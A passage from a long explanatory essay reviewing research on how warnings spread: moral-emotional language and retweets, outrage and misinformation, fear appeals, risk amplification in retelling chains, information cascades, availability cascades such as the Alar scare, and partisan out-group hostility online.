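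Positive feelings could also go with more sharing. In tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly celebratory, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. For climate change, only negative words went with more retweets. Anger was associated with more retweets for climate change but fewer for same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect. Sadness was the only specific emotion with a consistent result. It went with about 27% fewer retweets on average, as the theory of arousal predicts. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words were associated with a larger increase in retweets among people who shared the tweet author's politics than among others.

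A 20% gain in retweets is much larger than the 2.3% for a negative word in a headline, but the earlier model of sharing suggests that it may reflect a much smaller difference in how likely people are to share. If each sharer produces 0.8 new ones on average, people need to be only 3 or 4% more likely to share for the number of retweets to rise by 20%. For the many tweets that almost nobody retweets, though, people would have to be nearly 20% more likely to share to produce the same gain.

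### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 2017 results from the original data. They then applied the same method to six other sets of tweets and found moral contagion in only two, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The result for COVID-19 disappeared once they made the same adjustments as Brady and colleagues. In tweets about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% fewer retweets.

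Some of these failures are only weak evidence against the theory. The Brexit and Women's March sets each contained fewer than 6,000 tweets, and their margins of error were wide enough to include a gain of more than 10%. The 2016 election set contained only tweets that people had shared more than 1,000 times.

The more serious objection came from a deliberately absurd test, in which Burton and colleagues counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. In four of the six sets, tweets with more of these letters were shared more, by as much as 13% per letter. In five of the six, the letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. This may be partly because longer tweets contain more of every letter, but the researchers argued that a meaningless factor can pass the usual tests in such large and messy data.

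Burton and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. A few tweets receive 100,000 retweets while most receive none, and there is no obvious rule for whether to exclude the extremes or which features of a tweet and its author to adjust for. When they ran dozens of defensible combinations of these choices on their three largest sets, the association between moral-emotional words and retweets was positive, negative or absent, depending on the combination. The typical result was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller report and slightly negative for #MeToo. For the three letters, the typical result was positive in all three sets.

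### What the replication settled

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 new messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with about 15% more sharing. An early version that Hendrix reported on covered five disputes, including the death of George Floyd, mask-wearing during the pandemic and Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The team also pooled all the data they could find, 27 studies from five laboratories with 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 13% per word, with a margin of error from 6% to 20%, according to the abstract quoted in FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. Another version of the abstract gives 12%.

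This answers the objection that the 2017 result was a fluke of the three topics studied or of favorable choices in the analysis. Political messages with more moral-emotional words tend to spread further, though by less than the 20% originally reported. The effect also varies by topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found that in one debate on Chinese social media, moral wording related to fear increased reposts, while moral wording related to sadness did not.

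How researchers count moral language also matters. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify moral content in the nine sets from 2017 and 2021, and found a significant link with retweets in seven. Some of their estimates are several times larger than the dictionary ones, but the two aren't directly comparable. For COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller report, the dictionary figures they list match the 2021 results for moral-emotional words, while the language-model figures cover moral content in general. The project is still in progress.

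None of this shows that the words *cause* the sharing. If a video of a police killing appears, people may write "shame" and "evil" about it and also retweet anything about it, so the words and the retweets rise together even if the wording makes no difference. A larger sample would show the same pattern more precisely. Registering the method in advance prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the answer they want, but it cannot remove a hidden common cause, and the link between sharing and the letters X, Y and Z might well hold up in a registered replication too.

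Experiments can test for cause because the researchers decide which wording each person sees. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,498 participants, in which including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them. There is good evidence that such wording affects what people *say* they would share, and that it is associated with wider spread online. The effect on willingness to share plausibly explains part of the wider spread, but how much of the 13% it explains is unknown.

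Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel propose in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* that posts with moral-emotional words spread because people want to show which side they are on, the words catch their attention, and platforms reward the posts with likes and greater visibility. The claim about attention fits least well with the Upworthy results. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines with more moral words received fewer clicks, and that negative words helped less when moral words accompanied them. Moral language may do more to make people share a message than read it.

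### Outrage and sharing without reading

Moral outrage is anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, directed at whoever is responsible. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied whether it helps false and misleading stories in particular to spread. They examined more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and from 2020–21, and classified each link by the quality of the website it came from. They measured outrage by angry-face reactions on Facebook and by looking for it in the replies on Twitter.

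Links from unreliable websites drew more outrage on both Facebook and Twitter. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were on average almost twice as high for these links. Links that drew more outrage also received more shares, whether the website was reliable or not. On Facebook this association was somewhat stronger for unreliable websites, but on Twitter the pattern was inconsistent. Outrage seems to help false stories spread mainly because they provoke more of it, rather than because the same amount of outrage gets them more shares.

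Links that drew more angry reactions were also shared by more people who hadn't first clicked on the article. McLoughlin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that outraged people care less about accuracy and more about showing loyalty or taking a moral stand. But they found similar results for all the emotional reactions, including love and sadness, so the pattern isn't specific to outrage. Popular links also collect more reactions and shares of every kind. The researchers could adjust for audience size in the main comparison of anger and shares, but the direction of causation remains uncertain.

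Two experiments used headlines that fact-checkers had judged individually. In the first, 730 Americans saw 20 true and false headlines selected to provoke either a lot of outrage or a little. Participants were more willing to share the more outrageous ones, and the effect was about the same for true and false headlines. In the second, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy. They rated the true ones as more accurate on average, and outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false.

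If that is right, outrage helps false stories spread without making people worse at judging whether they are true. Someone can doubt a story and share it anyway because it would be outrageous if true, just as people share stories that would be interesting if true. However, the second experiment's estimate was very imprecise, so outrage could still impair judgment somewhat or even improve it. The researchers also chose different headlines for high and low outrage instead of rewriting the same ones, so the outrageous headlines may have been more surprising or important too.

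### When fear makes people turn away

Articles that made readers anxious were more likely to reach the most-emailed list, but words related to fear slightly reduced clicks on Upworthy. One possible explanation comes from research on health campaigns. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages about smoking or AIDS sometimes change behavior and sometimes fail.

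According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If either seems trivial, they ignore the message. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended precaution works and whether they can take it. They try to control the danger if they believe both, and otherwise try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the person who warned them is exaggerating.

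People who learn that their household's water contains a deadly parasite will probably boil it if they also learn that a minute of boiling kills the parasite. If they hear instead that the parasite survives boiling, the shops have no bottled water and the roads are closed, they may decide the whole story is a hoax.

A simpler explanation for why people don't act on hopeless warnings is that a precaution that barely works, like the filter that prevented only a hundredth of the harm, may not be worth taking. A household that skips it for that reason isn't in denial. The two explanations differ on what happens when a message becomes more frightening but offers no better remedy. In Witte's model, the precaution can become less attractive because more fear leads to more denial, whereas a worse danger can never have that effect on a household that is only judging whether the precaution is worthwhile.

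Most meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that efficacy messages help, but they differ on whether fear appeals backfire without them. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen concluded that strong fear appeals changed behavior most with strong efficacy messages and produced the most defensive responses with weak ones. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reviewed only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior. They found that a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, but few experiments met these criteria. The largest review, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, covered 127 papers and more than 27,000 people, and found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average (0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behavior. Messages that included advice about efficacy had a larger effect, but the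 reviewers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

The advice to tell people what they can do is therefore better supported than the claim that frightening them is dangerous. But most of these studies concern health risks such as smoking and disease, for which there is usually something a person can do. Participants also had little chance to scroll past the message, and the studies rarely measured sharing. A frightened person who can do nothing else about a danger can still forward the warning, so low efficacy might reduce action without reducing sharing. In the climate experiment described earlier, the effects on sharing and action also differed.

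### Reminders of death

Some warnings remind people that they will die, and practical advice cannot remove that fear. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, awareness of death would paralyze people if they had no defenses against it. When thoughts of death are conscious, people push them away by distracting themselves or insisting that they are young and healthy. When the thoughts are present but not conscious, people cling more tightly to the beliefs and groups that make their lives feel meaningful. If the theory is correct, when a warning forces people to think about their own deaths, some may stop listening before they consider whether it is true.

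Most of the experiments test the second defense. Usually, some participants write about their own death and others write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, all of them judge an essay that praises their country and another that criticizes it. In the early studies, Americans who had written about death favored the pro-American author more strongly than the other participants did. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a moderate average effect. But when journals prefer positive results, published experiments can show such an average even if the true effect is much smaller.

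Richard Klein and colleagues organized a replication called Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories tested about 2,200 people. They found almost no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Critics, including Pyszczynski, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. They reported an effect when they analyzed only the larger laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. Only a small part of the data therefore supports the theory, which is reason to be skeptical of the standard finding.

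The replication tested whether reminders of death make people defend their country, not whether people avoid such reminders. People could still avoid them even if the rest of the theory is wrong. The small drop in clicks for headlines with fear words is consistent with avoidance, but those words covered many fears besides death, and a headline can put readers off for other reasons.

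## What happens to a warning as it passes through a group?

Most of the studies of emotion examined how one person responds to one message. But a warning usually passes through many people, who retell it in their own words and look at what others are doing before deciding how to respond. Both habits can change what a group believes, and they don't always make it more alarmed.

### Retelling

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran an experiment similar to the children's game of telephone. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people to discuss triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical with disputed risks. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles that took different views of the chemical, then discussed it freely with a second person. The second person talked to a third, and so on down the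 chain. The researchers recorded the conversations.

Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second repeated 13 of them. Only three remained at the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what the first speaker in one chain mentioned was missing from what the first speaker in another said, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain ended with talk of Greenpeace protests and another with talk of breastfeeding.

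The tone survived better. Speakers dropped reassuring statements faster than alarming ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remained at the tenth position. The message contained fewer alarming statements than at the start, but they made up a larger share of it.

This happened partly because speakers adjusted the message to their own views. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to keep more of the alarming statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). The researchers also measured these opinions after the conversations, which may have influenced them. Listeners moved toward the tone of what they heard. In the researchers' model, a listener moves about 45% of the way from their earlier view to the message's. Someone who rates the danger at 40 out of 100 and hears a message that is 80% negative would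 move to 58, and would then pass on a more worried version than before.

When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this loop over 50 retellings, messages usually became either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending mainly on what the group already believed. A group that considered a chemical safe could turn an alarming message into a reassuring one. The real participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which may be why their messages moved toward alarm.

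Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar experiment with written messages. They gave the first person in each of 14 chains a set of articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, about nuclear energy in half the chains and food additives in the other half. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, and those about food additives did not. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how the messages changed, so these results don't establish that dread speeds up the process. With seven chains for each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

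Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy by splitting each chain after the fifth person and giving the sixth person in one branch the original balanced articles along with the latest message. These participants distorted fewer statements (20%, against 61% in the other branch), but their messages were not significantly less negative. People who knew more about the topic beforehand did pass on less negative messages. Correcting the facts late in a chain may therefore do little to change its tone, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

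### Stress can make people less responsive

Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that at least one kind of stress makes people exaggerate a danger less. About half of their 141 participants gave a speech for an imaginary job application and did mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive interviewers, while the rest did a similar task with no audience. Everyone then read the triclosan articles and wrote a message about them for another person.

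Reading the articles raised concern by 11 points out of 100 in the stressed group and by 23 points in the other group. The stressed group had started slightly more worried, so the two groups ended only about six points apart. But stressed participants also wrote less alarming messages, with 37% of statements negative, compared with 43% in the other group. The more a participant's level of the stress hormone cortisol rose, the less their concern increased.

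Popovic and colleagues studied only one link in a chain, and the job interview had nothing to do with triclosan. They suggest that people may pay more attention to bad news when the danger itself causes the stress, as in an epidemic. Unlike the hormonal response, self-reported stress tended to accompany greater worry about triclosan, and participants who felt stressed when they arrived wrote more negative messages.

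### When reassurance wins

Acting on a warning often means giving something up, unlike talking about triclosan. Shirado (2022), in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, included this sacrifice in an online game with 2,786 players. In each round, players started with $1 and lost it if a "disaster" struck before they left. Leaving was possible at any time but cost 50 cents. One player in each group knew whether a disaster was coming, and the others knew only that somebody did. In most groups, players could send their contacts a "Safe" or "Danger" signal. Those who escaped a loss earned five cents for every other player who made the right choice, so they had a reason to be honest.

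In the first round, when a disaster was coming, only about 20% of players left in time, and those with contacts did no better than those playing alone. False "Safe" signals outnumbered true warnings throughout the round because players preferred to signal that all was well. True and false signals traveled about equally far at this stage. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) studied an earlier one-round version of the game in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* and found that "Safe" signals also spread faster than "Danger" signals. Communication prevented needless evacuations, but in most kinds of network it also prevented necessary ones.

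This changed as players gained experience. Over four rounds, the share of players who left before a disaster rose by 22 percentage points among those playing alone, by 33 points in groups with fixed contacts, and by 47 points in groups where players could choose new contacts between rounds. By the last round, true signals spread further than false ones, and warnings rose sharply soon after the first reassurances. Players who had suffered a disaster were quicker to warn others and to leave. Players who could choose their contacts preferred people who had been right, so the informed player gained followers.

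Shirado tested whether the improved networks were enough by themselves. New players placed in copies of them did no better than other beginners. Groups also improved less when the informed player changed each round, because players could no longer tell from a good record whom to trust.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm always prevails over reassurance. They probably differ from those of the triclosan chains partly because of what the precaution cost. Leaving the game cost half of what it protected, so by the rule from the reservoir example it was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 50%, or somewhat less with the bonuses. The threshold for boiling the water was 2%. Players who wanted to keep their money also had a motive to believe the reassurance. But the stakes were tiny, and players learned within about a minute whether they had been right, which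 is practice that residents of a town that floods once a century don't get.

### How everyone can end up copying two people

Players in the game could see what others signaled but not why. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people see only what others chose. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

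Suppose the households on a street decide one after another whether to buy bottled water. Each has a home test that is right two times in three, and before any testing, the water is equally likely to be contaminated or safe. Households see what earlier ones did but not their test results. If the evidence is tied, a household follows its own test. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024) uses the same rule for ties.

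1. The first household has only its own test, so it follows it.
2. The second can work out the first household's result from its choice. If its own result agrees, it does the same. If not, the evidence is tied and it follows its own test. Its choice therefore reveals its result too.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third has two results on that side and at most one against, so it copies them whatever its own test shows.
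4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, which would have made that choice anyway. It is in the same position and also copies, as does everyone after it.

If the first two households disagree, their results cancel out and the third decides as if it were the first. A lead of two is therefore enough to make every later household on the street follow the majority.

Now suppose the water is safe. The chance that the first two tests are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The chance that both are right is 4/9, and the chance that they disagree is also 4/9, in which case the next two households repeat the process. The chance that the street locks in on the wrong answer is therefore

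1/9 + (4/9 × 1/9) + (4/9)² × 1/9 + … = (1/9)/(1 − 4/9) = 1/5

One time in five, everyone ends up buying bottled water unnecessarily. There is a 98% chance of lock-in within the first ten households. The error rate depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. It rises to two in seven if they toss a coin, as in the version described in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

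Copying still helps, since a household relying on its own test would be wrong one time in three. But the households leave nearly all their evidence unused. If 101 households compared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 1,000. The order of the results also matters, because two false alarms at the start of the street send everyone to buy bottled water, while the same two results further along might change nothing.

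The calculation is the same when the water really is contaminated. Four times in five the households rightly buy bottled water, and one time in five they all drink from the tap because the first few did. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can also spread false reassurance. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a real example of needless caution spreading through copying, in which patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

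In theory, these cascades break easily. A household that follows its neighbors despite its own test result is weighing two results against one. If the health department then publishes another equally reliable test that contradicts the neighbors, the evidence is tied and the household goes back to its own result. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, showed mathematically that a group can also avoid settling permanently on the wrong answer if people occasionally act only on their own evidence. The chance of error can still fall toward zero even if people do this less and less often as the line grows.

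### Repetition and the fear of speaking up

Real scares can persist despite evidence against them. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain this by combining copying with two other forces. One is the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Repeating a claim makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. The other is reputation, since people may endorse a claim or keep their doubts to themselves to win approval or avoid blame. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

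They call those who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs." These may be activists, officials, journalists or businesses, and their motives may be selfish or generous. For example, environmental groups publicize disasters to win stricter regulation, while companies publicize enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used early results from rodent tests to estimate that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* reported this in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for the message to reach people repeatedly through many outlets, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group to campaign against pesticides. Stores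 and schools removed apples, and one caller asked whether it was safe to pour apple juice down the drain.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk from Alar at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar wasn't dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein argue that parents took other people's alarm as evidence of danger, while officials who voiced doubts risked seeming indifferent to children with cancer.

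Not everyone accepts this account of Alar. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1998 article by David Rall and Philip Landrigan that defended the science behind the warning. They reply that disagreeing about one case disputes the example, not the theory. That's fair, but they chose cases in which the response seemed excessive, so the cases can't show how often such cascades mislead people.

It is also hard to know how much of the scare was a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein accept that there is no cascade if millions of people react to the same event and not to each other. A national broadcast about poisoned apples could have frightened many parents separately. Others may have decided that apples were easy to give up. For a parent who counts a child's cancer as a loss of $10 million, even the EPA's estimate of one in 111,000 makes the risk worth about $90 to avoid, and switching to pears might cost less.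 Neither explanation requires repetition or social pressure, and a history of the episode cannot distinguish them from a cascade.

The reputational part of the theory helps explain why a correction may fail. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that shared behavior is much more stable when people punish those who deviate from it. New evidence can change what a doubter privately thinks without making it safer to speak. The same pressure can suppress a true warning if the first person to mention a danger expects ridicule. Availability cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein say they often overcome public apathy about neglected problems, and include the campaign against smoking among their examples of cascades.

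### Hearing it from several people

In the earlier model of sharing, one exposure could be enough to make someone pass a warning on. When a step takes more effort or carries more risk, people may wait until several of their contacts have acted. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called this complex contagion, and it changes which kinds of network help a warning spread.

Suppose each household on a street knows the two nearest households on either side, and boils its water only after two households it knows have done so. If households 1 and 2 start boiling their water, household 3 joins in because it knows both. Household 4 then joins because it knows households 2 and 3, and the practice continues down the street. If each household's four friends instead live in random parts of a large city, households 1 and 2 have hardly any friends in common. Almost nobody knows two households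 that are boiling, so the practice stops. News that takes only one contact to pass on would spread much faster through the city than along the street.

Centola tested this in 2010 with 1,528 members of an online health community. Everyone in each comparison had the same number of contacts, but the contacts overlapped in some networks and were random in others. About 54% of people in the overlapping networks signed up for a health forum, compared with 38% in the random ones. In the one-round danger game, Shirado and colleagues found a similar advantage for overlapping networks in groups of 20 facing a disaster, but no clear difference in groups of 10, 40 or 60. The effect of overlap may therefore depend on group size and on what people have to do.

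Overlapping contacts also make confirmation less trustworthy, because one of the two neighbors that household 4 sees boiling water is only copying the other.

People who mostly listen to their neighbors can also end up in groups with opposite views. In *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception*, Moussaïd (2013) simulated 2,500 people who drew on the same balanced supply of news about a risk, ignored items far from their own view, and passed on the ones they found most convincing. When they talked a lot and looked up little news themselves, they split into worried and unworried clusters. They converged on a moderate view when they looked up a lot. The simulation shows that such a split can arise without slanted news, but not how often this happens in real groups.

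### How much is luck?

Luck mattered a good deal in the earlier model of sharing, and copying could make it matter even more. The best-known experiment on this question is Music Lab, whose results Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 people used a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about others' choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

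Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song finished first in one world and 40th in another. It was of middling quality, judging by its downloads among visitors who couldn't see other people's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between the worlds' rankings as positive but very low. Seeing the download counts also widened the gap between hits and failures. Still, the best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well.

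Unlike songs, warnings can be proved right or wrong by events, and people have stronger reasons to check them. But posts also display counts of likes and shares, so a warning that gets a few early shares by luck may gain more because of them. Nobody can rerun 1989 to see how often Alar would become a national scare. It is therefore risky to conclude that a famous warning succeeded because of its wording or its messenger, since a similar warning may have failed only because few people shared it in the first hour.

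### Why popularity is weak evidence of truth

The bottled-water example shows how little evidence a crowd can add. If the water is contaminated, the street settles on bottled water four times in five. If it is safe, this happens one time in five. Seeing the whole street buy bottled water therefore multiplies the odds of contamination by four, whether the street has ten households or 300. Two agreeing tests would do the same, since each doubles the odds.

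Popularity is even weaker evidence for a warning if some of the households only want to please their neighbors, or if they are all repeating one broadcast. It is stronger evidence if people have checked for themselves. A newcomer who asked three households for their own test results, and heard that all three had found contamination, would have better evidence than one who counted 300 households carrying bottled water.

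## Why do fears about political opponents spread so well?

The households in the bottled-water example all wanted safe water. In politics, people belong to rival camps, and a warning about one camp spreads mostly among members of the other.

A post reporting that a county clerk from the rival party has struck 2,000 legal voters off the rolls has several advantages over one reporting that engineers have found cracks in the county's dam, even though the dam could do far more harm. The post about the clerk names a culprit, so readers can be angry as well as worried. It tells them that their own side is under attack. Forwarding it shows friends which side the sender is on. Another story like it will also appear soon, whereas there may be no more news about the dam until it fails.

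The supply of outrageous stories about political opponents depends little on how most opponents behave. If a party has 40 million supporters and one in a million does something outrageous on any given day, that makes 40 true stories a day, even though almost everyone in the party behaved normally. Pasek and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* that constant exposure to stories like these is one reason Democrats and Republicans underestimate each other's support for democratic principles.

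People may also feel pressure to show loyalty. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarizes studies by You and Lee, who found that partisans seem to feel more pressure from their own side to dislike the other party than most of them would like. Someone who doubts the story about the clerk may forward it anyway because friends expect it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) argues in *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup* that people are most hostile to groups that live close by and differ only slightly from them, such as Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland, and not to distant foreigners. The examples are selective, and there is a simpler reason to worry more about a rival party at home than about a party on another continent. The rival party can win the next election and raise your taxes.

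### What a mention of the other side adds

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, cited earlier for its figures on negative words, was mainly about how people talk about the other party. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden collected 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted references to the other side (the names of its politicians and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing"), references to the author's own side, and several kinds of emotional word. The table shows the average change in shares for each additional word, adjusted for the account's follower count and other factors.

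| Kind of word | Change in shares per word |
|---|---|
| The other side | +67% |
| The author's own side | no clear effect |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The increase for words about the other side ranged from 29% to 57% among news outlets and from 58% to 180% among members of Congress. It did not differ clearly between the parties or between Facebook and Twitter. General labels such as "leftist" were associated with a 91% increase even without politicians' names, so Donald Trump's fame doesn't explain the pattern.

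Shares are a poor measure of fear. Words about the other side were associated with more than twice as many angry reactions on Facebook and, among news outlets, two to three times as many laughing ones. One of the most shared tweets from a conservative outlet mocked Joe Biden for a "brain freeze" rather than warning about him. One of the most shared Facebook posts from a liberal outlet announced Trump's impeachment, which would have spread however it was worded. Rathje and colleagues also couldn't see who shared the posts or how much the platforms' algorithms had promoted them. Their results show that posts mentioning opponents spread further than others in those years, but not that hostility was the cause or that readers became more afraid.

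When people feel that their own side is in danger, posts that express solidarity can do better than posts that attack opponents. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, used a language model to classify 62,118 Facebook posts by American partisan accounts in July 2024. In the week before the attempted assassination of Trump, hostility went with about 45% more engagement for both conservative and liberal accounts, a larger increase than solidarity did. After the shooting, solidarity went with 53% more engagement for conservative accounts, and hostility with only 20% more. After Biden ended his campaign, solidarity also moved ahead for liberal accounts, but only narrowly (91% against 79%). Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, found a similar shift toward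 solidarity among Ukrainian accounts after Russia's invasion in 2022.

### Why it matters whether someone is to blame

Psychologists who study blame have found that people tend to get angry when they think a person caused a misfortune, and to feel sympathy when they think circumstances did. Anger seems to make people share more and sadness less, so a warning that blames someone should spread more easily.

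*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* tested a version of this idea on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Hua Li, Qifang Wang and Renmeng Cao examined 189,872 posts about 105 events. The events were of three kinds: misconduct by police and other frontline officials, which people usually blame on individuals; disputes over education policy, which people usually blame on rules and institutions; and gender-based violence, which people blame on both.

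In posts about misconduct by officials, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. In posts about education policy, the increase was only 4%, and it disappeared or became a small decrease when the researchers limited the influence of frequent posters. In posts about gender-based violence, moral-emotional words were associated with 16% fewer reposts.

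The comparison between officials and education policy fits the theory, but the result for gender-based violence doesn't fit as well. Those cases usually have an obvious culprit, so having one isn't enough to make moral language spread. The researchers also assigned blame by topic and never measured whom readers blamed, and the topics differ in other ways. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that Chinese censors may be more likely to restrict angry posts about national policy than those about one police officer.

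If the theory is right, strong moral language may do little to spread warnings about a danger without a villain, because readers have nobody in particular to be angry with. A dam may crack because its concrete is old and because, over forty years, a series of officials each postponed repairs for understandable reasons. A new virus has no motives. Companies racing to build a dangerous technology may each be doing what they think their rivals will force them to do.

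People can often tell the same story with or without a villain. A reporter covering an unsafe dam who learns that an official hid an inspection report can write about the official instead of the dam's condition. That version would probably spread further, but it could also lead readers to think that firing the official will fix the dam.

### Why groups choose different dangers

Groups with access to the same facts often worry about different things. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to and focuses on those that help it defend its way of life. One of their examples was the Lele of central Africa, who suffered from many diseases but worried most about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. The Lele attributed these misfortunes to wrongdoing and usually blamed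 a powerful person, such as a village elder, rather than the victim.

This approach, known as cultural theory, also applies to modern politics. It predicts that people who distrust large corporations and want a more equal society will worry about pollution and nuclear power, because these dangers are reasons to criticize corporations. It also predicts that people who value order and rank will worry more about crime, and that those who value free markets will worry more about the harm done by regulation.

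The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues turned this into a theory about individuals, which they call cultural cognition. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. On Kahan's account, people tend to form beliefs about risk that protect their standing among those who share their values. A rancher's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a rancher who disagrees with the neighbors could lose friends and customers. The rancher may therefore be better off sharing their view, even if the country would be better off if everyone followed the evidence.

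In their best-known experiment on this, published in 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman had about 1,500 Americans read about a fictional scientist with a doctorate and a post at a leading university. Participants saw a passage in which the scientist called climate change either a serious danger or a matter of unsettled evidence, then said whether the scientist was a real expert on the subject. When the scientist warned of danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to say the scientist was an expert. When the scientist was reassuring, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to say so. The researchers found similar but smaller splits over nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

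Partisans can also disagree about what they have just watched. In *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* (2021), Trump supporters reported more negative tactics and fewer positive ones than other participants who saw the same protest, and they often remembered events that had not happened.

Critics of cultural theory have mostly complained that it predicts little. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reported that questionnaires based on it usually explained less than a tenth of the differences in how risky people think things are. The theory also leaves unclear how a society's need for cohesion influences what an individual member thinks, a gap Kahan's version tries to fill. Van der Linden, who co-wrote the study of out-group words, has argued that cultural cognition is partly circular. Its scales measure people's views on equality and government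 interference, so the fact that they predict views on environmental regulation may not be very informative.

Bayesian reasoning could also explain the experiment with the scientist, without any loyalty to a group. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a dam is safe and Bob is 90% sure that it's dangerous. They meet an engineer who they think is equally likely to be a real expert who is right 90% of the time or a fraud who guesses. The engineer says the dam is dangerous. Ann thought a real expert had only an 18% chance of saying so, against 50% for a fraud, so by Bayes' rule her estimate of the chance that the engineer is a real expert drops from 50% to about 26%. Bob thought a real expert had an 82% chance of saying so, so his estimate rises to about 62%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they now disagree about the engineer as well as the dam.

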